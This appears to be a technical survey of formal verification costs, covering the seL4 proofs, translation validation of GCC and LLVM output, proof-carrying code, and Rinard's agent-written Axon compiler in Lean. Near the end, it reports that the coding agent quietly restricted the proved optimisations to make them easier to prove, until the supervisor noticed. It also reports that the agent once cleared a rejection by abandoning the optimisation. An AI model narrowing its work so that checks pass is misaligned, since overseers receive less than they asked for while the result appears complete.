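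Outside the kernel, splitting works much better, because the kernel keeps programs apart. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes an autonomous Boeing helicopter whose mission computer ran on seL4. Engineers put the camera software and its Linux system in an isolated virtual machine and moved the communication and cryptography into separate components. Attackers who had full control of the virtual machine could not affect the flight. Nobody had to verify Linux, and the components the engineers relied on had no full proof of correctness, though they were written in a language that prevents crashes and memory errors. Splitting only works for properties that isolation can enforce, such as "the camera cannot send commands to the flight computer". It doesn't show that the flight computer flies the helicopter correctly.

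### Interactive proof and SMT solvers

Relative to the size of their specifications, the solver-based systems in the table needed less proof text than the interactive ones. Heiser estimates a reduction by a factor of five from the lines on his graph, though he doesn't claim the lines predict anything. The last column of the table suggests a factor of about three, if we compare seL4 and SeKVM with Ironclad and the second Verus system.

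Neither number comes from a controlled comparison, because no specification appears in the table twice. A thousand lines of specification in Isabelle may also cover more or less behavior than a thousand in Dafny. The lock server from the section on decidable logic is closer to a controlled comparison, since researchers verified it in both Coq and Ivy, although the two versions of the protocol were not identical. A line of proof also takes different amounts of work in the two kinds of tool, because solver-based tools do the small steps automatically.

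It is hard to tell how much of the work of verifying seL4 a solver could have done. Solvers are good at proving that each operation preserves the invariants, but the published effort figures do not separate that from the work of coming up with the invariants. Heiser thinks it unlikely that anyone will verify something as complex as seL4 with automatic provers any time soon.

Changing the system may reduce proof effort more than changing the prover. Hyperkernel needed very little annotation, but only after its designers had given it a finite interface. So part of the apparent reduction in proof effort comes from a simpler kernel, and you can't see this from the code size or the specification size.

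### Proving only that nothing goes wrong

Many projects prove only that a program has no run-time errors, such as an overflow or a bad memory access, and not that it does its job. The specification is then the same for every program, so a tool can generate it, and the annotations are usually far lighter. In the Thales trial from the previous section, 7,000 lines of Ada reached SPARK's Silver level in under a person-day, whereas the proof of seL4's 7,500 lines of C took 11 person-years. The comparison is far from fair, because Thales had picked code that suited the tool and Ada prevents many errors that C allows, but the choice of code alone does not explain a difference this large.

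*seL4*, a version of the 2009 paper for a wider readership, explains that the tools used in the seL4 proof generate an obligation for each pointer access, to show that the pointer is non-null and correctly aligned. These obligations are typically easy to prove. Many of the invariants that support them require kernel objects to have the right type and not overlap, and Isabelle could prove automatically that large parts of the code preserve the typing invariants. Most of the effort went into other invariants, about how seL4's own algorithms work.

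However, the two groups are connected. Removing an object and giving its memory a new type are the two operations for which type safety is hard to prove, and they are the main reason for many of the deeper invariants, including the ones about capabilities above. Even a proof of safety alone therefore takes a lot of work for a kernel that manages memory this way. SPARK avoids the problem by keeping such code outside the subset or by restricting pointers, so its proofs take little effort partly because of the kind of program it accepts.

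### Keeping the proof up to date

A proof about code stops applying when the code changes, so somebody has to repair it. The table shows how much work this took for seL4. The figures for the small optimisation, the fast path and the scheduler come from *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014), and the others come from the 2009 paper.

| Change | Extent | Work to repair the proof |
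|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day of coding | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing calls | A day to design and write | Under a person-week |
| "Fast path" for passing messages | One heavily optimised route through the kernel | 5 person-months |
| New scheduler design | Small edits wherever the kernel uses the scheduler | 9 person-months |
| Single-use reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
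| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code changed, 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |

The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much proof work it requires. The last change in the table touched or added code equal to about half of the existing prototype, and repairing the proof took 32 per cent of the time already spent on verification. Reply capabilities touched less than a twentieth of the code but took 17 per cent of the original proof effort, which is several times as much relative to their size. The large change mostly added new invariants that the rest of the kernel also had to preserve, whereas reply capabilities broke existing ones. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under controlled conditions, and now it had to do so in the middle of passing a message. Some facts the proof needed there turned out to be false, so the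 team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

The two-step structure of the proof helps with smaller changes. The fast path altered the C code but not what the kernel does, so most of the proof repairs were in the second, smaller step. In another case, the team cut a planned optimisation from about 20 lines to one because an invariant they had already proved showed that the rest was unnecessary.

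Proving new properties can also mean changing old proofs. The team took 7.4 person-months to prove that seL4 enforces integrity, meaning that programs cannot modify data without permission. They could work with the short abstract specification because the existing proof extended the result to the C code. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months. The team spent 20.4 of these on the confidentiality proofs themselves, and 18.5 on removing choices that the abstract specification had left open and updating the earlier correctness proofs to match.

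In return for this effort, the team avoids fixing bugs in code it has proved. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, despite frequent tests and more than a decade of use. This record is unlikely to be due to a lack of testing, because developers have found defects in configurations that the proof does not cover, in start-up code, and in hardware assumptions.

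Code changes can also wait for their proofs. The seL4 developers usually try a change in an experimental branch and talk to the verification team before adding it to the main kernel, because adding it means the proof must be repaired. When Klein et al. wrote in 2014, they had built a faster way to search the scheduler's queue and a way to interrupt a long capability deletion, but neither had been verified. They expected verifying the second to take significant effort.

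## How often do validators of compiler output reject correct translations?

The seL4 proof covers C code, but the processor runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it, and compilers make mistakes. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers with random programs and reported 325 previously unknown defects.

*Translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced in 1998, checks each run of a compiler instead of proving the compiler itself correct. A checker called a *validator* compares the source program with its translation and accepts the translation only if it can prove that the translation does nothing the source forbids. The source program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. Pnueli and colleagues validated the output of a non-optimising compiler from SIGNAL, a language of stream equations like Lustre, to C.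 Optimising compilers are harder to validate because they move, merge and delete code. Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so validators also reject some correct translations.

### Moving a load out of a loop

This example, simplified from *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000), shows how the proof works. A program fills an array with the values g·i + 3, where g is a global variable in memory. The source is on the left and the optimised output is on the right.

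```
i = 0                     i = 0;  k = g;  v = 3
while i < n:              while i < n:
    a[i] = g*i + 3            a[i] = v
    i = i + 1                 i = i + 1
                              v = v + k
```

The compiler has moved the read of g out of the loop and replaced the multiplication with a running total, v. To accept this, the validator needs a *simulation relation*, which pairs points in the two programs and lists facts linking their variables at each pair. At the top of the two loops, the facts are that i, n and memory are the same in both programs, that k = g, and that v = g·i + 3. The proof then goes as follows:

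1. On entry i = 0, so v = g·0 + 3 = 3, and k has just received the value of g.
2. Both programs test i < n, so they either both run the loop body or both leave.
3. Both write to a[i], and they write the same value because v = g·i + 3. Memory stays the same in both.
4. The new v is g·i + 3 + g, which equals g·(i + 1) + 3, the required value for the new i.
5. The write to a[i] has not changed g, so k = g still holds.

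Step 4 needs the rule that multiplication distributes over addition. Step 5 needs the rule that a[i] and g occupy different memory. The program never checks i against the length of the array, so a write past the end could overwrite g. The source would then use the new value and the output the old one. C leaves the behavior of such a program undefined, and both GCC and Necula's validator assume that two distinct global variables never overlap. If the validator lacked either rule, it would reject this correct translation.

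Reordering additions needs just as much care. Suppose the source adds four 8-bit numbers in the order ((a + b) + c) + d. The output adds a to c and b to d in one vector instruction, then adds the two sums. Ordinary 8-bit addition wraps around, so both orders give the same result. But LLVM can mark an addition as never overflowing, and if a marked addition does overflow, its result is meaningless. If a and c are 100 and b and d are −100, the running totals in the source are 0, 100 and 0. The output computes 100 + 100 = 200, above the signed 8-bit limit of 127. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) report in *Alive2* that LLVM made this change and kept the marks. The developers fixed the bug by dropping them. A validator must therefore reject the reordering if the output keeps the marks and accept it otherwise.

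The output may also differ from the source in permitted ways. In C, a signed 32-bit addition is undefined if the result exceeds 2,147,483,647, but x86 and ARM processors wrap around. *Alive2 Part 1*, a blog post that introduces the Alive2 validator, explains that a compiler may turn undefined behaviour into wrap-around but not the reverse. A validator that demanded identical behaviour would reject ordinary compiled additions.

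### Rejections by optimisation

Necula validated an unmodified version of GCC, which did not supply a simulation relation. GCC can write out its intermediate code after each *pass*, a stage that makes one kind of change, and the validator compared each version with the next. It matched the branches of the two versions using clues such as the order of function calls and GCC's serial numbers for instructions. Then it collected an equation, or *constraint*, for each fact that had to hold, and simplified the constraints until none remained. The table shows how often each stage failed when GCC 2.91 compiled its own 5,909 functions. Necula got similar results for the Linux kernel.

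| GCC pass | Branches not matched | Constraints not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Branch optimisation | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Common subexpression elimination (reusing a value already computed) | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Loop optimisation | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Register allocation | 0% | 0.1% |
| Instruction scheduling | 0% | 0.01% |

The share of functions affected is larger than these percentages suggest. Necula reports that some optimisations cause a false alarm in about 10 per cent of functions. Checking one pass over GCC produces about 1.6 million constraints, or 270 per function, so nearly every function would contain a failure if the failures were spread evenly, but they cluster. Judging from Necula's logs, a single wrongly matched branch seems to generate many false constraints, which cannot be solved.

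Necula meant a person to examine each alarm and decide whether the compiler or the validator was at fault, but he counted every failure as a false alarm in his percentages. At a failure rate of 3.5 per cent, a pass with 1.6 million constraints leaves about 56,000 unsolved, far too many to examine. He also ran an older GCC on programs known to trigger two of its bugs, and the validator caught both. For the bug in loop unrolling, it also raised three false alarms in a program of only 100 lines.

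*Evaluating Value-Graph Translation Validation for LLVM* (Tristan, Govereau and Morrisett, 2011) checks seven LLVM optimisations together. The validator turns each version of a function into a graph that links every value to the values it depends on, then simplifies the graphs to make them match. For example, the source might compute x = a·(3 + 3) and return x + x, while the output computes a·6 and shifts it left by one bit. Replacing 3 + 3 with 6, and x + x with a shift, makes the two graphs identical. The rules rewrite expressions the way LLVM tends to, so the validator does little work when LLVM has changed little.

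On 12 programs, including GCC, SQLite and a Perl interpreter, the validator accepted about 80 per cent of functions. It did best on SQLite, at nearly 90 per cent, because Tristan and colleagues had used SQLite to choose the rules. The results varied with the optimisation:

- Global value numbering finds computations that must give the same result, including reads from memory. It was the hardest to validate. With no rewriting rules the validator accepted about half of the changed functions, and the rules raised this considerably.
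- Loop-invariant code motion moves computations out of loops. The validator accepted 75 to 80 per cent with no rules and only slightly more with all of them.
- Sparse conditional constant propagation replaces values that never vary and deletes branches that never run. The results were very poor without rules, but rules for arithmetic on constants and for merging branches brought the compression program bzip2 to 100 per cent.

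Adding rules to the validator would eliminate many of the remaining rejections. For example, a loop may call `strlen(p)` on every iteration to find the length of a string. LLVM has built-in information about this function and moves the call before the loop, so it runs only once. The validator has no rule about `strlen`, so it rejects the change.

Tristan and colleagues assumed that LLVM was always right and counted every alarm as false. The 20 per cent is therefore an upper limit on false rejections for these functions, though real LLVM bugs are probably too rare to change it much. The total seems to include functions that LLVM left unchanged, which pass trivially, so the rate among changed functions is probably higher. Just one optimisation that fails validation counts against the whole function, so the figure is hard to compare with Necula's pass-by-pass results.

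A compiler can reduce false rejections by giving the validator information about the changes it made. Tristan and colleagues describe a validator by Kanade and colleagues that relied on heavy changes to GCC 4.1.0 and gave no false alarms on three optimisations, including loop-invariant code motion. It could not handle functions of more than a few hundred instructions, and LLVM functions often have several thousand.

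### A whole kernel at two compiler settings

In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) extended the seL4 proof from about 9,500 lines of C to 11,736 machine instructions. They compiled the C with unmodified GCC 4.5.1 and translated both the C and the binary into one simple graph language. A search program looked for a proof that the two graphs agree, and a checker replayed the proof using two SMT solvers.

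Loops show why the search is needed. If a loop runs exactly four times, GCC may replace it with four copies of its body. The checker first proves that the source program never reaches the top of the loop a sixth time, because it gets there once for each of the four iterations and once for the final test. The checker can then treat the loop as finite code and compare it with the copies. If a loop has no small limit on its iterations, the search must find matching points in the two loops and a relation between their variables. The checker proves this relation by induction.

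At GCC's -O1 setting, which applies fewer optimisations than -O2, Sewell and colleagues proved every function that the earlier seL4 proof covered, so no rejections were left to classify as false or real. At -O2, seL4's usual setting, they proved the vast majority of functions without loops. An unproved function at -O2 could contain a compiler bug, or the search could have missed a proof. Using -O1 instead of -O2 slows the kernel's system calls by 15 to 20 per cent. Trustworthy Systems says that its researchers have since built similar tools for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

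The 100 per cent at -O1 does not carry over to ordinary C. The validator could assume that the kernel's pointers are valid because the seL4 proof had already shown it. The team had also rearranged the kernel's data structures to remove unused padding bytes, and the kernel never takes the address of a local variable. *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation* (Rose and Bansal, 2024) points out that earlier validators of assembly code generally assumed that programs never take such addresses. If a function creates an array whose length depends on its input, the source refers to the array by name, but the assembly only subtracts a number from the stack pointer. Rose and Bansal's validator pairs each such subtraction with an allocation in the source and proves that the addresses agree. They tested it on C functions of up to about 100 lines.

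### Accepted, refuted or undecided

Alive2 is a validator for LLVM's intermediate code, designed to avoid false alarms. It reports a violation when an SMT solver finds an input on which the output code does something the source does not allow. If the solver runs out of time or memory, Alive2 reports that instead. To keep queries finite, it unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and ignores any run that would go further. It is therefore not sound for loops, because it misses bugs that appear only after the limit. The limit sometimes has to be high because one iteration of a vectorised loop can do the work of 32 source iterations, so Alive2 must unroll the source loop 64 times to cover two vectorised iterations. Higher limits cause more timeouts.

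Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests, which include about 36,000 functions that exercise changes to the intermediate code. It reported 121 violations, and they traced the cause of each. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail when an outside tool runs, so at most 12 per cent of the reports were false. They reported 47 bugs to the LLVM developers, who had fixed 28 by the time the paper came out.

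Three violations arose because developers had not agreed whether LLVM's language requires a "not a number" value to keep its exact bits when converted from integer to floating point and back. Either answer makes some existing LLVM optimisations wrong. Until the developers choose one, nobody can say whether rejecting those optimisations is a false rejection.

Results differ for ordinary programs. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs at LLVM's -O3 setting and compared each function before and after every optimisation. For the three larger programs, they compared functions before and after batches of optimisations instead. They skipped unchanged pairs, which were the majority. The solver had one minute and 1 GB of memory for each attempt.

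| Program | Changed pairs | Validated | Violation | Timed out | Out of memory | Unsupported feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 2,203 | 15.1% | 0.5% | 24.5% | 8.9% | 51.1% |
| gzip | 2,607 | 33.9% | 0.2% | 34.7% | 2.3% | 28.9% |
| oggenc | 1,767 | 24.9% | 0.2% | 33.3% | 4.1% | 37.5% |
| PH7 | 5,548 | 25.1% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 0.6% | 49.7% |
| SQLite | 12,097 | 19.1% | 0.3% | 17.4% | 0.8% | 62.4% |
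| All five | 24,222 | 22.1% | 0.3% | 22.6% | 1.9% | 53.0% |

(The totals leave out a few pairs on which the solver gave up for other reasons.)

Alive2 almost never reports that a translation is wrong, but it validates fewer than a quarter of them. A project that shipped only validated code would have to treat every undecided translation as rejected, for a total rejection rate of 78 per cent. Even if we ignore unsupported features, about half of the translations time out or run out of memory. The most common unsupported features were function pointers and library functions for text and input. These results are from a 2021 version, and developers can add support for such features one by one, but the timeouts are harder to remove.

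A restricted language removes many of these difficulties. P4, a language for programming network switches, has no pointers or unbounded loops, so equivalence between two P4 programs is decidable. *Gauntlet* (Ruffy, Wang and Sivaraman, 2020) combined validation with random program generation and testing, and found 96 bugs in P4 compilers in eight months. The main P4 compiler project now runs the tool on its code changes. Ruffy and colleagues argue that this approach rarely works for general-purpose languages because validators raise more false alarms than compiler developers will tolerate.

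### A proof for the validator itself

Validators can have bugs. Necula's validator was about 10,500 lines long, roughly the size of one GCC pass, and he relied on people being able to inspect its rules. Proving the validator sound in a proof assistant is a stronger approach. Leroy did this for parts of CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, and showed that an unproved compiler with a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler.

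During register allocation, a compiler has to place many variables in a few registers, and two variables whose values are needed at the same time must not share one. Finding a good assignment takes complicated heuristics, which CompCert's developers left unproved. Instead, each time a program is compiled, a short validator checks the assignment against a list of pairs of variables that must not share a register. The developers proved a single theorem, covering all programs, that any assignment that passes this check preserves the program's behaviour, however the heuristics found it.

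The theorem puts no limit on false rejections, so the developers have to measure them by testing. Register allocation causes few false rejections because the validator checks for exactly the property the allocator is designed to produce. A validator for a broad set of optimisations has no such simple test.

### Stop, fall back or ask a person

The effect of a false rejection depends on what the build system does next. If it stops with an error, one false rejection blocks the whole program. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, and the validator wrongly rejects each with a probability of 0.1 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all of them pass is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so nearly two builds in three would fail. At the 20 per cent rate that Tristan and colleagues measured, almost none would succeed.

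The build system can instead keep the unoptimised version of each rejected function, as Tristan and colleagues do. Every program then builds, and a false rejection only makes the program slower. If the rejected functions take up a share f of the optimised program's running time and run s times slower without optimisation, the total running time grows by a factor of 1 + f(s − 1). With f = 0.2 and s = 2, the program takes 20 per cent longer. The slowdown is much larger if the rejected functions contain the busiest loops, which is quite possible because a function with more optimisations has more chances to be rejected.

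Another advantage of falling back is that nobody has to find out whether the alarm was false, because the build discards the optimised code either way. The method relies on the unoptimised code being correct, and it needs the code before and after the change to be in the same language. If a validator rejects the translation from C to machine code, there is no earlier machine code to return to, so the build must try a simpler translation. Compiling the whole seL4 kernel at -O1 to get a fully validated binary is a version of this.

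Sending each rejection to a person makes sense for compiler developers, who want to find bugs. But if 10 per cent of GCC's 5,909 functions raise an alarm, somebody has to read about 590 functions for one pass. *Alive2 Part 2* explains that Alive2 skips optimisations it does not support, so that people don't waste time on false alarms. Skipping them can miss bugs, which is acceptable in a tool for finding bugs but not in a checker that decides what ships.

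### Code from a language model

A validator can treat a language model that rewrites a function for speed as another unproved optimiser. Necula's method of matching branches would work poorly here because it relies on GCC's serial numbers, which the model does not preserve. The graph rules for LLVM would also miss rewrites that LLVM never makes. Alive2 needs only the two versions of the function, so it suits this use better.

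In LLM-Vectorizer, presented in 2025, Taneja and colleagues used a language model to turn ordinary loops into vector code, with test results as feedback, and Alive2 to check the outcome. They had to add their own techniques so that Alive2 could handle the loops. Alive2 validated 38.2 per cent of the vectorisations on TSVC, a standard set of test loops. The rest include both wrong code and code whose correctness Alive2 could not determine, so the 38.2 per cent figure does not show how often the model was right.

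A rejection does little harm in this setting because the original loop can still be used. The model can also try again, which a conventional compiler pass normally does not. Lampo, another system from 2025, prompts a model to improve a short piece of LLVM code and returns Alive2's counterexample if the proposal is wrong. But an accepted loop may still fail on arrays longer than Alive2's limit covers. For safety-critical code, the loop would also need a proof by induction, like those for the seL4 binary.

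## What does it cost to ship a certificate, and is proving the generator once cheaper?

Many of the validators in the previous section had to infer facts that the compiler already had when it changed the code. The compiler can save them this work by shipping those facts as a certificate. Another option is to prove the compiler correct once, for every program, so that no run needs a certificate.

### Proof-carrying code, step by step

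Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed proof-carrying code as a way for an operating-system kernel to run machine code from an untrusted source at full speed. In their example, the kernel keeps two 8-byte words for each user process, a tag and a data word. A process may install a small program that reads both words, but the program may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the tag's address in register r0, and the data word is 8 bytes further on. This program adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it:

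```
    ADDQ r0, 8, r1     r1 = address of the data word
    LDQ  r0, 8(r0)     r0 = data word
    LDQ  r2, -8(r1)    r2 = tag
    ADDQ r0, 1, r0     add 1
    BEQ  r2, L1        skip the write if the tag is 0
    STQ  r0, 0(r1)     write the data word back
L1: RET
```

The kernel and the author of the program then proceed as follows:

1. The kernel publishes a *safety policy*. Its precondition states that r0 holds a valid 64-bit number, that the program may read addresses r0 and r0 + 8, and that it may write to r0 + 8 if the word at r0 is not zero. The policy also lists the inference rules that proofs may use, and it includes a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, the *verification condition*.
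2. The author runs this procedure, which goes through the program from the last instruction to the first. Each read adds the requirement that its address is readable, and each write that its address is writable. A branch adds a condition to the requirements that follow it. The result here is that r0 + 8 and r0 + 8 − 8 must be readable, and that r0 + 8 must be writable if the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is not zero.
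3. The author proves that the precondition implies this formula. The only arithmetic needed is r0 + 8 − 8 = r0. Machine addition wraps around, so this holds only because r0 is a valid 64-bit number, which the precondition guarantees.
4. The kernel receives the code and the proof, computes the formula again from the code, and checks that the proof establishes that formula. If it does, the kernel runs the code with no further checks.

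If somebody changes the program in transit so that it writes to the tag, the kernel's formula will require the tag's address to be writable, which the old proof does not establish. A change that leaves the formula the same would pass, but the changed program would still be safe.

The kernel has to trust the policy and the proof checker, which took about five pages of C. It checked the proof for this example in 1.4 milliseconds on a workstation with a 175 MHz processor. Necula and Lee also wrote four packet filters, programs that decide which network packets an application receives:

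| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code, proof and symbol table | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.8 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.1 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.7 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.4 ms |

An instruction on this processor takes 4 bytes, so the files were between 5 and 12 times the size of the bare machine code. But the filters ran about ten times faster than the kernel's usual interpreted ones, and about 25 per cent faster than filters with an added check on every memory access. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the certificate after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the added checks. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so this took about 1 second and 28 seconds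 respectively.

These filters are an easy case because they have no loops. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they call a toy, found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds, though it sometimes got stuck until a person added a fact such as "r1 > 0 implies r1 ≥ 0". A program with a loop also has to carry a loop invariant. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula gives the example of a routine that adds up a list. Its invariant states only that one register holds a list and another holds an integer, because the property being proved is type safety. A compiler can write such invariants from the types of the registers in use, but Necula calls finding loop invariants in general "very difficult". He therefore proposed *certifying compilers*, which generate the proof while they translate the code.

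### Replacing the proof with hints

A full proof spells out every step, including steps that the checker could easily find by itself. Leroy points out that it is enough to send hints that let a specialised checker rebuild the proof with little computation. For type safety, the hints can be type annotations, as in the maps that Java compilers now put in class files.

George Necula and Shree Rahul developed a more general method in 2001. Their checker searches for the proof, and the certificate is a string of bits that specifies which rule to apply whenever several would fit. A choice between four rules takes two bits, and a step with only one possible rule takes none. For type safety of machine code compiled from Java, these strings averaged 12 per cent of the size of the code, about a thirtieth of the size of earlier proofs. Certificates for simple properties can therefore be much smaller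 than the code. They can still be very large when a general solver writes out every step, as in BCF's 17,244-byte proof for a few instructions.

### Certificates that compare two programs

The proof for the tag program shows that it touches only permitted memory, but not that it adds 1 rather than 2. In *credible compilation*, which Martin Rinard proposed in 1999, the certificate shows that the compiler's output does what its input does. In the previous section, Necula's validator had to infer that k = g and v = g·i + 3 at the top of a loop. A credible compiler writes these facts into the certificate, so the checker only has to test them.

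Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, describes a modern compiler built this way. Each optimisation in Axon produces a new version of the program and a certificate with three parts:

- Facts about each program separately, such as "x = 5 at this instruction".
- Facts that link the two programs, such as "a in the new program equals a in the old one".
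- For each step of the new program, the matching path through the old one, which may have no instructions, one or several.

For example, an optimisation may replace the two instructions t = a·b and s = t + c with the single instruction s = a·b + c. The certificate matches the new instruction with the path of two instructions it replaces, and states that a, b and c each have the same value in both programs beforehand. The checker computes s symbolically in each program, gets a·b + c both times, and accepts. If a later instruction still used t, the certificate would also need a fact linking t to the new program.

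The proof behind this step depends on how Axon defines the combined instruction. Axon's definition rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, but the real processor rounds only once, at the end. The compiled program's result can therefore differ from the defined result in its last digits. Rinard mentions the mismatch himself.

### A compiler written by a coding agent in 34 days

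Axon translates a small Fortran-like language into assembly code for ARM processors. The language has numbers, Booleans, one-dimensional arrays, `if` and `while`, but no procedures. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, wrote all of the compiler and its proofs in Lean in 34 days, while Rinard supervised. He read none of the code that the proofs or the checker cover.

The agent proved the two basic translation steps correct for all programs. The first breaks expressions into simple instructions, and the second turns these into assembly code. The optimisations that run between these steps are unproved, but each comes with a certificate, and the compiler discards any optimisation whose certificate fails.

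| Part of Axon | Lines of Lean, without comments |
|---|---|
| Whole project | 38,188 |
| Theorems and their proofs | 30,997 |
| Certificate checker | about 1,000 |
| Proof that the checker is sound | over 4,500 |
| All optimisations, including the code that writes certificates | about 1,350 |

Overall, the project has about four lines of proof for every line that isn't proof. The first version of CompCert was almost exactly as long, at about 38,000 lines, 76 per cent of them proof. It took about two person-years. But C is far more complicated than Axon's language, and Rinard considers it almost certain that the agent's training data included earlier verified compilers.

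Axon uses more than 5,500 lines for a checker and its proof, to guard against errors in 1,350 lines of optimisations. This is worthwhile when the optimisations change. For example, the agent suggested a new rule for choosing which variables to keep in registers and wrote it within minutes. The rule made some programs up to 1.85 times faster, and it needed no new proof because the checker examined the result of every use.

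A certificate can fail for three reasons, and each occurred while the agent was building Axon:

- The optimisation was wrong. An early version assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop kept that value throughout the loop. The checker rejected this for a loop that set the same variable to several constants. For loops with only one such assignment, the assumption was true, so the faulty optimisation was still useful.
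- The certificate was wrong. An optimisation correctly removed an assignment whose result the program never used. Its certificate, however, claimed that the variable still received the assigned value.
- The checker was too narrow. It could handle comparisons with a variable on the left, such as x < 5, but a correct optimisation produced one with the constant on the left, such as 5 > x. Fixing this meant extending the checker to general expressions and then updating its soundness proof.

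A compiler that rejects every program can still satisfy a correctness theorem, so Axon also has a *totality theorem* that the compiler produces assembly code for every well-formed program. "Well-formed" mainly means that the program passes the type checker and avoids a few reserved names. The theorem is possible because the basic translation never depends on a certificate. If it did, the checker might reject a correct translation, and the compiler would produce no code.

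Rinard compared Axon with GNU Fortran on the 24 Livermore benchmarks, which are small numerical programs. Axon's optimised code took 2.18 times as long as Fortran's at -O2 (geometric mean). It was slower on 22 of the programs and took 6.7 times as long in the worst case. It was faster than unoptimised Fortran on 21. Part of the gap comes from array bounds checks, which the Fortran programs did not have, weaker register allocation and missing vector instructions, none of which results from using certificates.

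Compiling is much slower in Axon than in Fortran. The largest benchmark took 103 seconds in Axon with optimisation and 0.14 seconds in Fortran at -O2. Without optimisation, Axon took about a second.

### Rejections that the benchmarks did not show

Axon's developer and agent had tested it mainly on the Livermore programs, so the optimisations' certificates might have passed only for similar programs. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, therefore had an agent generate random programs and repair the cause of every rejection. The first half-hour of testing produced 21 combinations of an optimisation and a failed check. After 13 repairs, the tests ran for four hours without another rejection. Two other methods of generating programs then led to only one more repair.

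Six of the 13 repairs changed an optimisation, and seven extended the checker to accept correct work it had been rejecting. For example, the checker had required a matching path for a branch that the program could never take. Each of the seven also required changes to the soundness proof. According to Rinard's figures for the successful repair sessions, a change to the checker cost about $16 on average and a change to an optimisation about $5.

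Fewer rejections did not always mean more optimisation. In one case, the compiler correctly moved constants out of a loop, but the certificate included a claim that they held their values even on a path that skipped the loop. The agent made the compiler abandon the optimisation in such cases, so the rejection disappeared but the code was no faster.

In the same campaign, the agent tested the machine model, Axon's formal description of what each processor instruction does, along with the unproved code that prints the assembly text. It ran 8,200 random instruction sequences, and 82 per cent exposed a fault. Compiled programs are not random sequences, so this is not a rate of wrong compilations. Five repairs removed all the faults. One fault reversed the order of negative numbers in floating-point comparisons. Another made the printing code always use the same register, whichever one the instruction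 specified.

Neither Axon's theorems nor its certificates could have caught these faults, because the proofs assume the machine model is correct and don't cover the printer. In proof-carrying code, the receiver computes the formula to be proved from the machine code it is about to run, so it doesn't have to trust a printer, but it would still have to trust its own model of the processor.

### The same optimisations, proved and certified

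*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) compares the two routes directly. Rinard had Claude Code write the same three optimisations twice, once with certificates and once with a proof covering all programs. The optimisations remove code that can never run, remove assignments whose results are never used, and replace variables with known constants. Claude Code added the code that removes unused assignments to the existing pass for unreachable code.

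| Work | Agent's active time | Tokens generated | Lines of code added | Lines of proof added | Supervisor's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code, certified | 0 h 18 min | 0.5 million | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable code, proved | 5 h 58 min | 12.3 million | 549 | 4,348 | 21 |
| Unused assignments, certified | 1 h 5 min | 1.9 million | 287 | 0 | 7 |
| Unused assignments, proved | 8 h 11 min | 16.4 million | 734 | 8,158 | 37 |
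| Constants, certified | 1 h 10 min | 1.8 million | 149 | 0 | 15 |
| Constants, proved | 9 h 40 min | 17.9 million | 1,079 | 6,131 | 59 |
| Updates to the certificate checker | 3 h 55 min | 7.0 million | 157 | 791 | 24 |

The proved versions took between 7.6 and 19.9 times as much of the agent's time, which Rinard summarises as roughly a tenfold difference. The tenfold figure leaves out the time the agent spent updating the checker so that it would accept correct certificates. Including that time lowers the ratio to between 3.5 and 4.3. Rinard treats the updates as shared infrastructure because later optimisations can use them too, but a project with only three optimisations would still have to spend time on them.

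The comparison also started from a working checker. Its soundness proof has about 4,500 lines, slightly more than the proof for removing unreachable code, so someone who wanted only that optimisation would save little by building a checker first. Proving all three optimisations took about 18,600 lines, against about 5,300 for the checker and its updates. By this rough count, the checker reduces the total proof work by the second or third optimisation.

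The agent also repeatedly made the proved versions do less to make them easier to prove. At first it replaced unreachable instructions with ones that stop the program rather than deleting them, which would have required changing branch targets. In the pass for unused assignments, it handled only three of nine kinds of assignment and counted an assignment as unused only if the program never read its variable anywhere. Rinard noticed these restrictions and had the agent remove them, which took several more sessions.

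The agent chose slower algorithms for the same reason. Its first proved analysis of unused assignments repeatedly went over the whole program until nothing changed. At Rinard's direction, the agent switched to keeping a list of the places that still needed work, which made the analysis 137 times faster on average. The proved optimisations still took much longer to run than the certified ones, excluding the time to write and check certificates.

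Checking takes most of the time in the certified versions. On the largest benchmark, replacing constants took 25 milliseconds, writing the certificate took 4, and checking it took 401. The proved version needed no check but took 4,127 milliseconds because its algorithm was much slower. Neither version was consistently faster across Rinard's 24 benchmarks. For constants, the proved version was faster on 13 programs, mostly small ones, and the certified version on 11. For the combined pass that removes unreachable code and unused assignments, the proved version was faster on 23. Checking takes a smaller share of the time for more complicated optimisations. In Axon, it took under 2 per cent of the time spent on register allocation.

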